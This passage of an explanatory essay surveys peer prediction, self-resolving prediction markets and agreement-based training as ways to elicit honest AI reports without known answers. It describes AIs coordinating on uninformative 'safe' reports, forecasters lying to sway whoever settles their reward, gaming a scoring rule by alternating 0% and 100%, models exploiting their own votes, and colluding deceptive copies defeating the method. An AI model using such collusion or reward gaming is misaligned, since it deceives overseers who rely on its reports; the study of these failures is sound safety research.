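A more serious problem is that, even when these conditions hold, both AIs can do better by ignoring what they saw. If both always say "safe", each has a loss of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when both are honest. Neither gains by being the only one to report a warning, so this is also an equilibrium. Economists call it uninformative because the reports no longer depend on what either AI saw.

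The AIs could also coordinate on a real but irrelevant feature of the text. If both said "unsafe" whenever the removed text was mostly in English, their reports would predict each other very well but contain no information about safety.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market that uses a later forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each of the others receives

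r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the final one. This is Hanson's market scoring rule, with the final forecast replacing the outcome. If a forecaster raises the probability that the filter is safe from 50% to 70%, it gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if the final forecast is 40%.

#### Why the final forecast must come much later

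A forecaster may mislead the person whose forecast determines its reward. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the first forecaster's evidence justifies a forecast of 49%, but stronger evidence would have justified 99%. The next forecaster has almost no evidence, so it believes whatever it hears. If its forecast settles the market, an honest first forecaster gets a log score of about −0.69, while one that lies and says 99% gets a better score of about −0.06.

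The remedy is to let enough new evidence arrive before the final forecast that the lie barely affects it. The amount needed depends on how reliable the evidence is. If every forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 21 later pieces of evidence are enough to keep a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of its own belief. If the evidence points the right way only 60% of the time, 149 pieces are enough.

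Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if there is enough later evidence. They assume that the forecasters are perfectly rational, share a prior, and maximise their expected reward. Every forecaster must have useful evidence, and different evidence must lead to different forecasts. The forecasters' evidence must also be independent given the truth, so that one forecaster's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A market of 21 copies of one model would badly violate this condition, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

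#### Forecasters who repeat one another

Uninformative equilibria remain, but they are less attractive than in ordinary peer prediction. If every forecaster says 90%, nobody after the first improves on the previous forecast, so the scoring rule gives the later forecasters no reward. Honest forecasters can expect a higher reward. This gives the group less incentive to ignore its evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that training will lead models to the honest equilibrium.

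Small changes to the rules can bring the temptation back. Suppose the market scores each forecast against the one made a fixed, even number of steps later, so that forecasters are rewarded sooner. They could then alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast would be the opposite of the previous one and identical to the one it is scored against, which makes its reward infinite under the log score. Scoring every forecast against the same final forecast prevents this.

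The design has only theoretical support so far, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that earlier tests of peer prediction gave mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a prediction market on replications that the organisers settled on the final prices because the replications were late. The market had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how they would behave if they knew that only other people's forecasts mattered.

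### Training language models on agreement

The simplest way to train a language model without known answers is to reward it for agreeing with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This can help because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt.

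Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can also make errors permanent. If 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, 30% are right and the rest are scattered, training rewards the wrong answer and makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. The result also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards based on a model's own outputs helped Qwen models with a strong background in mathematics and science do better on new problems. A small Llama model without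 that background did not improve in this way until the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning.

#### When wrong votes do little harm

Majority voting often works well despite these failures. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that errors cancel out over many questions if they have no common pattern. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the training update stayed the same, but reversing the same share according to a single rule destroyed it. Training on correct answers still produced a better model in the end.

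Errors on unsettled claims are likely to follow a common pattern. A model that underrates slow-moving dangers will probably do so on every question about them, so its answers will agree with one another despite being wrong.

More reasoning does not make agreement between answers better evidence that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The overall harm was modest because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

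#### Rewards that a constant answer can't win

Some forms of peer prediction give no reward for always saying the same thing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several different models judge whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they split the answers into two batches and computed, for each batch,

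(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right)

using the number of answers in each category. They then multiplied the two results to get the reward. If a batch of ten has five answers that both call right, three that both call wrong and one disagreement each way, the result is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. Two such batches earn 14 × 14 = 196. A judge that always says "right" earns zero, because both products are zero.

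But a judge that reverses every verdict also earns 196, because each batch then gives −14 and the minus signs cancel. The formula therefore rewards informative judges without establishing which of their labels means "true". To address this, Chen and colleagues keep the judges close to a starting policy, such as truthful reporting, so the developer needs another reason to believe the judges start out honest. They report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, without changing the models' weights.

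#### Repairing a deceptive model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, went further and used peer prediction to train a model. Several models answer a question in their own words. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's reward is

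log(probability after) − log(probability before)

The AI earns 1.10 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, and loses 0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 5%.

Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters and no access to the right answers. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

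A small expert may work better than a large one, because a capable expert can already predict much of what the other models will say, so an honest answer adds little. In one comparison, the scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Developers can test several experts on questions with known answers and choose a good one, but they would then have to assume that it also works on questions without known answers.

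The method also needs enough honest participants. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher than honesty once at least two of the four models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty usually still scored higher. The proofs cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes, so they offer little protection if every participant is a copy of the same deceptive model.

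The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method does better in science and mathematics because models' initial beliefs differ less there. If so, it will be least reliable on contested questions of judgement, such as whether a better data filter is worth the loss of rare languages.
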